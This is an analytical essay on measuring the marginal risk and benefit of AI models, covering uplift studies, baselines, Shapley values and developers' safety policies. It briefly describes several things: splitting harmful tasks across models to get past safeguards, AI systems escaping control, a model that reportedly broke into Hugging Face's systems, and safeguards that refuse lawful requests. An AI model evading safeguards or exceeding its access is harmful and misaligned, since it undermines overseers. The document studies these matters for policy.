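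A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that the number of attacks could soar once an attack becomes very profitable, and would rather ask experts directly about the total damage. In the ransomware baseline, each group of about ten people takes in $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If AI doubled a group's success rate, it would take in $4.2 million, and other criminals would probably notice. Experts who are asked directly about total damage can take this into account, but it is harder to find out why two of them disagree. An assessor could ask both questions and investigate any large gap between the answers.

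### Guesses about rare events

Murray and colleagues tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice bad numbers. They sent the expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a common type of crime, and nobody has comparable experience of epidemics started by lone attackers.

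Even for ransomware, the results are very imprecise. With the AI of October 2025, the 5th and 95th percentiles of simulated harm from attacks on small firms are about $9 million and $1.75 billion a year, which differ by a factor of about 200. That range is based on the language model's estimates, and human experts were less certain about AI's effects.

The average damage H is especially easy to underestimate, because a few disasters can account for most of it. If 99 attacks cost $0.8 million each and the hundredth costs $800 million, the average is $8.8 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack will give a figure eleven times too low. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) does this for attacks by programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya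 did in 2017.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves and suggests using them mainly to choose which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. This seems right for the cases above. A range from $9 million to $1.75 billion can't show whether a model exceeds a $100 million limit, but the calculation behind it can show which abilities would raise the harm most.

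### Defenders' use of AI

Murray and colleagues leave out new defences that use AI, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Clymer and colleagues account for better defences by lowering either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. For the invented example, where attempts rise from 10 to 20, the table uses a lower chance of success.

| Effect of defenders' AI | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Extra successes |
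|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Stops half of successful attacks, whether or not the new model exists | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Stops half, but only if the new model exists | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Stops 79%, but only if the new model exists | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the second row, defenders would have had equally good tools without the new model, so a developer who credits the model with those tools, as in the third row, understates the harm it adds. The last row shows how effective the defence must be for the release to add no harm. If the model attracted no new attempts, stopping 58% would be enough.

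These figures assume that attackers choose their victims at random. If attackers can tell which firms have good defences, they will attack the others instead, and protecting half of the firms may prevent far fewer than half of the successful attacks. But if defences spread widely enough to make the crime unprofitable, some attackers will give up, and N will fall as well as p.

Defenders can also reduce the damage without stopping any attacks. Recovery accounts for about four fifths of the cost in the ransomware scenario, so AI that halved the cost of restoring a firm's computers would lower the damage per attack by 40%. A trial that measured only whether attackers got in would miss this benefit.

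## Estimating the benefit on the same baseline

A model benefits its users mainly by letting them finish tasks more cheaply or quickly than they could with the next-best tool. An assessor can calculate this benefit as a social saving and then correct it for the tasks people would not do without the model.

### A newer model compared with an older one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of how much time a newer model saves on one task. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

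Suppose researchers do 10,000 such tasks a year with Fable 5, and their time costs $100 an hour. Saving 3.6 hours on each task would be worth $3.6 million a year. If the elasticity is −1 and working time is the only cost, correcting for changed behaviour reduces this to about $2.6 million.

The pilot covers only one task, and METR publishes it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. The speed-up also measures only human hours, not the cost of running the models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.6 per token, the unit of text developers charge for. If both groups used tokens at the same hourly rate, the Fable 5 group would pay about 10% more to reach the same result (2 × 4.4 ÷ 8 = 1.1). The difference would be larger if Fable 5 did more work on its own between instructions.

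Opus 4.6 was probably not the next-best alternative when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic already sold Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at the same price as Opus 4.6, so Fable 5 probably added less than the 1.8 suggests.

Most productivity trials compare AI with no AI. In one such trial, an earlier one by METR, experienced open-source developers were 20% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its data as unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably include many of those AI helps most, so losing them makes the estimated benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

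A trial that compares two models avoids the main problem, because nobody has to give up AI, but it can't measure how much AI helps in total. A proposal on LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, would compare new models both with each other and with no AI. Researchers would estimate once how long about 50 tasks take without AI, then pay people to do them with each new model, at roughly $10,000 per model. Because the times without AI would be estimates, only the comparison between models would rest entirely on measured times.

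### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) imagines a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on changes to a program. Each document or change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a change and the engineer still divides the day equally, daily output goes from four changes to eight, while the number of documents stays at four.

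With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The increase in value lies between these two figures. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it rises by 41%. The gap between the two uplift figures is wider in METR's other example, where a change used to take five hours and now takes one.

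| Measure | Changes twice as fast | Changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The bottom row corresponds to a social saving, because it assumes people would do the same work without the innovation as they do with it. In the right-hand column, AI appears to save 16 hours in an eight-hour day. Fogel's wagon calculation had the same flaw, because it included the cost of shipments that farmers would never have made by wagon. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has reduced the time it takes.

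The ranking in the table holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR warns that people may misjudge the speed-up, or use AI partly to learn how to use it, and that the ranking could then reverse.

Counting output has the same weakness as measuring uplift on new tasks. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, assuming the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

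### Open models used in place of closed ones

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) made an estimate much like Fogel's for long-distance freight. They studied OpenRouter, a service through which companies buy access to open and closed models, in the summer of 2025. For the open models people were using, they found the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well and calculated what the same usage would have cost on it. The extra cost was 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, this gives a saving of $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

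The baseline is the cheapest equivalent closed model, with the number of tokens held fixed. The saving is small partly because the closed model was often cheap, as boats were in Fogel's study of railroads, and partly because open models handled only about a fifth of the tokens.

Some of the saving is a transfer rather than a gain to society. Usually only the developer and a few partners sell a closed model, so its price can be well above the cost of running it, like the canal tolls in McClelland's example. But Nagle and Yue suggest that competition from open models keeps closed models' prices down. If so, users would have paid more without open models than the calculation assumes.

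Their headline figure is much larger: $24.8 billion a year, which users would save by switching from closed models to open ones that are both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Users had not switched, so open models had not provided this benefit.

Fogel's first figure for long-distance freight similarly implied that shippers were wasting money on trains, until he added the hidden costs of using boats. Nagle and Yue list possible hidden costs of open models, including the work of adapting software to a new model, security risks, and having no large company to hold responsible. They also list mistakes, such as believing that an open model exposes a company's data to competitors. The $24.8 billion is available only to the extent that it comes from mistakes rather than hidden costs, and the data can't separate the two.

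These figures are also getting old, and OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens at 69.1%, more than three times the share Nagle and Yue found, so the realised saving has probably grown.

### Chatbots as a whole

*What is Generative AI Worth?* uses a baseline of no AI. In March 2026, economists surveyed about 2,000 American adults for the paper, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50 to give up the tools, and the median user about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. An earlier calculation by one of the economists, Avinash Collis, gave $97 billion for 2024. The paper's July 2026 survey gives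 $183 billion, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

Almost half of the $124.50 total comes from the roughly 12% of users who would have refused even $500 to give up access. The calculation values their access at exactly $500, so they contribute $60, but their true valuations are unknown. The survey answers are also hypothetical.

This estimate is like one for removing the whole railroad network, with the demand correction that Boyd and Walton applied to passengers. People who would do less without a chatbot can allow for that in their answers, so the assessor doesn't need a separate correction.

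The value of a single chatbot is more like that of a railroad line with a competitor's line beside it. People who used several AI tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations. This is a weak sign that the tools are close substitutes. If they are, dividing the $172 billion among them by market share would greatly exaggerate what each one adds.

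### The whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports his estimate as less than 0.66% over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's gain is roughly the cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by their share of GDP.

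The baseline is an economy that does those tasks without AI. Like Fogel's total for all freight, which was at most 4.7% of GNP, the result combines a saving with the share of the economy it affects. But Fogel chose assumptions that favoured the railroads, which made his small answer convincing. The review describes Acemoglu's estimate as deliberately conservative, so a small answer is weaker evidence that the true gain is small.

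According to the International Center for Law and Economics, other economists disagree with Acemoglu mostly about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how much they invest in reorganising around it. A table from Apollo Academy (2026) lists the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of a 1.5% gain by 2035 and Baily and colleagues' estimate of 5–10% over ten to fifteen years, which assumes that AI spreads as widely as information technology did in the late 1990s.

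Anthropic used the same theorem and got a gain of roughly 17%, about 25 times Acemoglu's. It found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that Claude cut the time for each by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because the tasks people give Claude are not typical of the broader categories the calculation puts them in. For example, a chatbot may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person but speed up the rest of a translator's work far less.

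Adding an economy-wide gain to the consumer surplus from chatbots would probably count some benefits twice, because almost half of the people in the March survey used AI for work.

### The consistency rule

In this invented example, a task costs $10 with a new model, $12 with its nearest rival and $100 without AI. People do 4.34 million such tasks a year with the new model, and the elasticity is −1.

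| Alternative | Saving if people did the same number of tasks | Gain after allowing for fewer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $391 million | $100 million |
| Nearest rival | $8.7 million | $8 million |

Even after the correction for demand, the model appears to be worth more than twelve times as much with one baseline as with the other.

Suppose criminals also use the model and do $52 million of damage a year with it. They would do $40 million with the rival's model and $2 million without AI, so the model adds $12 million of harm compared with the rival and $50 million compared with no AI. An assessor can combine the benefits and harms in four ways, shown here in millions of dollars a year.

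| | Harm compared with no AI (50) | Harm compared with the rival (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit compared with no AI (100) | +50 | +88 |
| Benefit compared with the rival (8) | −42 | −4 |

Only +50 and −4 are valid. If B and R are the benefit and harm with the model, and B₀ and R₀ are the benefit and harm in the baseline, the net gain is

(B − B₀) − (R − R₀)

and B₀ and R₀ must describe the same world. A developer who reports +88 gives the new model credit for $92 million of benefits that users could have got from the rival, while subtracting the harm that criminals could have done with the rival. A critic who reports −42 makes the opposite mistake.

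The two valid results are compatible. In the example, AI of this kind is worth having, but this release makes things slightly worse. With only the rival's model, society gains 92 − 38 = $54 million compared with having no AI. Releasing the new model lowers that gain by $4 million, to $50 million.

Published results are easy to mismatch in the same way. METR's speed-up of 1.8 is for Fable 5 relative to an older model, while the biology trials compare AI with internet search. Weighing one result against the other would not give the net effect of either AI or a new model. Productivity trials that compare AI with no AI are a better match for the biology trials, as long as the participants without AI can still search the internet.

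The rule also applies to safeguards. If an assessor measures harm with a model's safeguards on, they should measure the benefit with them on too, because safeguards also block some lawful requests. Willison reports that Fable 5's safeguards block requests often enough that Anthropic lets customers send a refused request to another model automatically. For those customers, a mistaken refusal reduces the benefit by the difference between the two models' answers, plus any delay.

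### Different alternatives for users and attackers

An analyst can use the same baseline world for benefit and risk and still assume that different people would use different tools in it. If a developer withholds a model, lawful users might turn to a rival's closed model while attackers download an open one.

Suppose the criminals in the example could do $47 million of damage with an open-weight model, because it has no effective safeguards. They would choose it over the rival's closed model, so the new model would add only $5 million of harm. If lawful users would still choose the rival, the benefit remains $8 million, and the net result changes from a loss of $4 million to a gain of $3 million. The two groups use different alternatives, but the baseline is the same because both alternatives exist in the world without the new model.

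Many of the reasons Nagle and Yue give for companies staying with closed models don't apply to criminals. A criminal has little use for a supplier with legal liability or a trusted brand, and may prefer a model whose developer can't monitor its use. But a firm with its own engineers may easily switch to an open-weight model that a novice criminal can't install. In that case, a new closed model with weak safeguards would add little benefit and a lot of harm.

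The result can depend heavily on how many users would switch to the rival. If 10% of lawful users would go without AI instead, and their gains are typical, the benefit rises from $8 million to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 100 = $17.2 million. An assessor who may choose a separate alternative for each group could easily pick the combination that gives the answer they prefer, so each choice needs its own evidence about what that group would do.

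The benefit and the harm may also last for different lengths of time. Suppose an open-weight model as good as the new one comes out after five months, and criminals switch to it at once. The new model then adds a total of about $2 million of harm. If lawful users stay with closed models, and the rival doesn't improve, they gain $16 million over two years. If they switch as quickly as the criminals, they gain only about $3 million. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found that many customers still paid for closed models when better, cheaper open ones were available, which supports the longer period. The later rise in open models' share on OpenRouter suggests that lawful users may now switch sooner.

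## Adding up the contributions of many models

Fogel valued the railroads by imagining the economy without any of them. If he had instead removed one company's lines at a time and added up the losses, the total would have been smaller, because where two companies served the same cities, freight could have moved to the other company's trains. For the same reason, estimates of the risk that each AI model adds can all be correct and still sum to far less than the risk the models create together.

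### Ten small increases

Suppose 1% of attempts at a harmful task succeed, and ten successive models each raise the success rate by 20% of its previous value. If the limit is a doubling of risk, each model is well under it when compared with its predecessor. But after the tenth model, the success rate is 6.2% (1.2¹⁰ is 6.2). An assessor who compared every model with the original 1% would have found the fourth over the limit, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

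The increases add up to the total if the assessor measures each one in percentage points from the model before. The first model adds 0.2 points, the tenth adds 1.03, and all ten add 5.2. The assessor gets a smaller sum by asking how much the rate would fall if each model alone were withdrawn today. Without the tenth model, attackers would go back to the ninth, and the rate would fall by 1.03 points. Withdrawing any of the other nine would have no effect because attackers have already moved on, so the ten reductions sum to a fifth of the total increase.

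In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga worry that a post-AI baseline hides this kind of growth. The AI researcher David Krueger, who criticizes the whole concept of marginal risk, adds that developers can stay under any limit by taking smaller steps. For example, if a model that multiplies the risk by 2.5 would break the limit, a developer could reach about the same level within the limit through two releases that each multiply the risk by 1.58.

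Krueger suggests that a limit could apply to how fast a lone developer's marginal risk rises, though he has seen nobody propose one. With many developers, such a limit would have to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and reaches 3.3 times its starting level in a year.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

Contributions can also overlap when developers work in parallel. A commenter replying to Krueger imagines several developers, each trying to build a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. All are equally likely to succeed first, and the first system determines the outcome, because a safe one would stop dangerous ones from following. With n developers, the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

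| Developers | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The three developers are identical, so each can truthfully say that the risk would be 86.4% without it and that it adds only 2.88 points. Together, the three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. The rest isn't counted in any developer's marginal risk, because the other two would probably cause the catastrophe anyway.

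The overlap is this large only because the risk is so high. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, three of them would create a risk of 2.67%, and the last to enter would add 0.88 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. So if the developers' chances are independent, a developer can call its contribution negligible only when the others have already made the catastrophe likely.

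The overlap grows when the developers' chances of success are linked. If their technology were so similar that they all succeeded or all failed, the risk would be 72% however many developers there were, and each of the three could claim to have added nothing to it.

### Dividing the total

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides a total among several parties by averaging what each party adds over all the orders in which they could have entered. With three developers there are six orders, and each developer comes first in two, second in two and last in two. A developer adds 72 points when first, 14.4 when second and 2.88 when last, so each one's share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points. The three shares add up to 89.28 points. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers this method to comparing the world with and without one party, because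 that comparison can give strange results when several parties are involved.

It is a reasonable way to divide a cost. If a government wanted the developers to pay for emergency preparations in proportion to the risk they create, charging each for 2.88 points would leave more than nine tenths of the cost unpaid.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to what the government should do next. Suppose the government can either persuade one developer to stop or pay for defences that lower the risk by 10 points. The developer's Shapley value is 29.76 points, but stopping it lowers the risk by only 2.88, so the defences are the better choice. Persuading two developers to stop would lower the risk by 17.28 points, and persuading all three would lower it by 89.28. The government therefore has to compare what would happen under each policy rather than rely on Shapley values or individual marginal risks.

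Shapley values also depend on who is counted as a party. Suppose all three developers need chips from the same supplier. If the supplier is counted as a fourth party, its share is 61.92 points and each developer's share falls from 29.76 to 9.12, even though the facts are the same. The method doesn't determine whether a chip supplier should bear any blame.

The same averaging can divide a risk among causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that develop AI faster than they would under a common rule, both because a commercial prize favours whoever arrives first and because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. The average is 65%, though 91% is the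 relevant figure for a policymaker who could remove only the prize.

### Matching a rival's safeguards

Safeguards can be expensive and slow to build, so a company may question keeping strict ones when a rival offers an equally capable model with weak ones. Criminals can already use the rival's model, so weakening the company's own safeguards would seem to add little risk. Tse and colleagues similarly write that releasing an open-weight model adds minimal risk if the model only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Several developers' safety policies allow for this argument.

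For deliberate misuse, the argument works only under Williams and colleagues' three conditions: attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 1,000 attackers succeed 2% of the time with the rival's weakly protected model and 1.2% with the company's well-protected one. If they all use the rival's model, 20 succeed, and the company can weaken its own safeguards without changing that number. But if 600 use the company's model because it is the only one they have heard of, about 15 succeed in total, and weakening its safeguards to the rival's level raises the number to 20.

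Such ignorance is plausible, because perhaps nobody has published what the rival's model can do. Switching is probably easy in most cases, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, but it may be hard if the rival's model is open-weight and attackers have to run it themselves.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) provide experimental evidence against the third condition in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. A capable model with good safeguards did the difficult parts that looked harmless, and a weaker model without good safeguards did the easy parts that were plainly malicious. The combination produced hacking scripts and other harmful material much more often than either model alone.

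This evidence is indirect because the experiment paired a strong model with a weak one, while the argument for matching a rival concerns two models of similar ability. Two such models can still have different strengths. The experiment also shows a limit of safeguards, since the strong model helped without producing anything malicious.

#### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice or encouraging someone's delusions, because a rival's weak safeguards don't affect a company's own users. Suppose a company has 200 million users and its safeguards keep serious accidents to one per million users a year, while a rival with 50 million users has two per million. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it causes 200 more accidents a year, which is twice the rival's total.

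If several AI systems each pose a small, independent risk of escaping human control, the total risk is almost the sum of the individual risks, whichever companies built the systems. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make them more dangerous together than separately. While the risks are small, a developer can therefore hardly use a rival's carelessness to excuse the risk it adds itself. That excuse holds only when the probabilities are as high as those in the three-developer example, where the situation is already desperate.

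#### Mistakes and races

Even where the argument is sound, a company can easily misjudge a rival's model and its safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. Companies may also be biased towards thinking their own safeguards are better than a rival's, and competition gives them a motive to believe it.

If every company matches its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that takes currently available open-weight models into account, because the result then depends on how much risk other companies tolerate. Counting models that rivals have not yet released would be worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and that these expectations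 could all prove correct.

### Whether other companies' risks are an excuse

Krueger objects to the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. He imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. He argues that the existence of another, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's work acceptable. In his view, "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but rarely when everyone's lives are at stake. He also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

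Biologists sometimes reason as the careless laboratory might. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so an outside body can limit the total risk.

Krueger's numerical objection was that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. Dividing the risk of human extinction by ten would not make it acceptable. The three-developer example, given in reply, shows that the marginal risk can be much smaller, about a thirtieth of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and amended his argument. But the example also shows that marginal risk can be tiny when catastrophe is almost certain, which is a good reason not to rely on it as a measure of safety or as a developer's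 defence.

He also pointed out that with a risk this high, the first developer has no reason to start, since it would face a 72% chance of catastrophe from its own project. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Everyone prefers to hold back as long as everyone else does, so the developers mainly need to trust one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by going ahead whatever the others did. The game depends on what the developers believe about the risk, and a company that puts it at 1% may well go ahead alone.

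#### What one company can change

Another commenter thought Krueger had missed the argument that people at safety-minded AI companies usually make, which is that they improve the odds, not that they add only a little danger. The three-developer example can test this claim. If the third developer has a 40% chance of making its system safe, instead of 10%, the total risk is 79.4% with all three developers and 86.4% without the third. The third developer's entry lowers the total risk as long as its chance of making its system safe is above about 19%.

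That is a real defence, because a company can't choose what its rivals do. But it works only if the newcomer is almost twice as likely as the others to get safety right, and companies have strong reasons to overestimate their own chances. Krueger replied that he was objecting to marginal risk as an accepted industry standard, not to particular people's reasons for their work.

The calculation also assumes that the other two developers carry on as before. In Gan's model, each company develops faster when it has more competitors. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes in this version that the number of companies doesn't affect the danger at a given speed, so the whole increase comes from faster development. A newcomer that counted only the danger of its own system would leave this increase out of its estimate.

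Some people defend staying in the race by arguing that a company has more influence there. One writer in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* would rather see a large company plan a coordinated slowdown, and develop the technology to verify one, than stop alone and become irrelevant. Protesters have marched on AI companies' headquarters to demand that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. A company that made this promise would give up nothing until its rivals agreed, so the fear of becoming irrelevant is no reason to refuse.

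Gan's model suggests how much a company could achieve by slowing down on its own. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

| | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that company, 35% for each of the others | 57% |
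| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% each | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule would, which supports the view that companies need to act together. But it also lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which no company could dismiss as negligible. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and assumed many of the other inputs. If the commercial prize were smaller, the rivals might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

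### Railways, reactors and asbestos

The European transport rule known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so risk cannot build up through a series of small permitted increases. Under such a rule, ten new models in a row would leave the success rate in the first example at 1% or below.

The safety rule for trains would need changes before it could apply to AI. A new train often replaces an old one, but a new model usually joins the models already in use, so total accidents can increase even if each model is as safe as the last. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as the state of the art. If a company could choose its least careful rival as the benchmark, it could use the rule to justify weakening its own safeguards.

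Other industries set fixed limits that don't depend on competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

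These limits keep the standard from weakening, but they apply to each flight hour or plant, so the total risk still grows with the size of the industry. To cap the total, a regulator would need to tighten the limits as the industry expanded. Such limits would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody can yet estimate the risk of a catastrophe precisely enough to check it against a limit of one in a million.

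Courts have faced harms for which everyone's marginal contribution is zero. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct. None of the five mining companies meets that test, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. Some legal systems therefore drop the test when several parties contribute to a harm, and hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers. The Shapley value would assign each company a fifth of the harm.

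The same reasoning could apply to AI companies if, for example, someone used several image models to make fake sexual pictures of the same person. Williams and colleagues think a company would be in a particularly weak position if it had introduced safeguards and then relaxed them to match a rival, because it could hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable.

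## How company policies and law set the baseline

Most large AI developers publish a safety policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the developer would then add. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a policy, at least six of which took rivals' models into account. The table applies the baselines of those six to the earlier invented example. In that example, 2.4% of attempts at a harmful task succeed with a new closed model, 2.2% with a rival's closed model, 1.8% with the best downloadable model and 1.0% with internet search.

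| Developer and date of policy | What the developer compares a model with | Uplift in the example, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For biological weapons, the tools of 2021 | about 2.4 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, the best AI models of 2023 | at most 2.4 |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | 2.4, or 1.09 if "tools" include AI models |
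| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | 1.33, or 1.09 if "tools" include closed models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For protection against theft, public models with weaker security | 1.33 or 1.09, depending on which models count |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | 1.09 |

The policies mostly use words such as "material" and "significantly" instead of a ratio. If every developer treated a doubling as dangerous, the same model would need stronger safeguards at OpenAI, probably at Anthropic and perhaps at Amazon, but not at the other three.

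Developers revise these policies often, so the wording that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may have changed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September OpenAI was still assessing its new model Astra under the existing policy.

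### Comparisons built into a threshold

Meta's threshold is the hardest to reach. It applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning it "would not occur without this particular model". If this test is taken literally, two equally capable models can never both meet it. If Meta and a rival released such models on the same day, an attacker who lost access to one would use the other. Neither model would be unique, although together they had made the attack possible. The asbestos companies escaped the "but for" test in the same way.

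Only the first model with a particular dangerous ability could meet Meta's test, and it would no longer do so once another developer had a model with the same ability. The test also excludes any attack that people occasionally carry out without AI, no matter how much more likely the model makes it.

On a looser reading, the test is about probability. If the number of attempts stays the same, the share of successes that depend on the new model is

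(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the example, this share is 58% compared with internet search and 8% compared with the rival's model. If Meta asked whether a successful attack more likely than not depended on its model, the share would have to exceed one half, which requires p₁ to be more than twice p₀. This looser test is therefore the doubling rule with rivals' models in the baseline, and a model released soon after a similar one would rarely meet it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

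Google DeepMind's comparison concerns how well it protects a model's weights from theft. The company may lower its security level if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security". This makes sense when the other model is open-weight, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can download. It makes less sense when the other model is public but closed, because a thief with Google's weights would avoid the filters and monitoring that the closed model's customers have to get past.

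### Clauses about a rival's weak safeguards

OpenAI keeps the comparison with rivals separate from its thresholds. A model can cross a threshold whatever other companies have released, but OpenAI may then require weaker safeguards if another developer has an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI attaches four conditions. It must

1. rigorously confirm that the situation has changed;
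2. assess that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, also requires OpenAI to share information supporting its claim to be more protective. However, it covers a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's announcement mentions only a release. Criminals can't use an unreleased model instead of OpenAI's, so such a model gives OpenAI no good reason to weaken its filters.

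The fourth condition, that the company stay stricter than its rival, provides little protection by itself. In the earlier example, 600 attackers used the company's model and 400 used the rival's, and matching the rival's 2% success rate raised the total from about 15 successes to 20. If the company instead stayed slightly stricter, with a success rate of 1.9%, the total would be 600 × 1.9% + 400 × 2% = 19.4. This would prevent less than one of the roughly five extra successes.

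The second condition could prevent all of them, but only if OpenAI knew that 600 attackers would not switch and considered five more successes meaningful. Williams and colleagues note that a company would first have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase. The requirement to acknowledge the change may be the most useful of the four, because it lets outsiders challenge the other three judgements.

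### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

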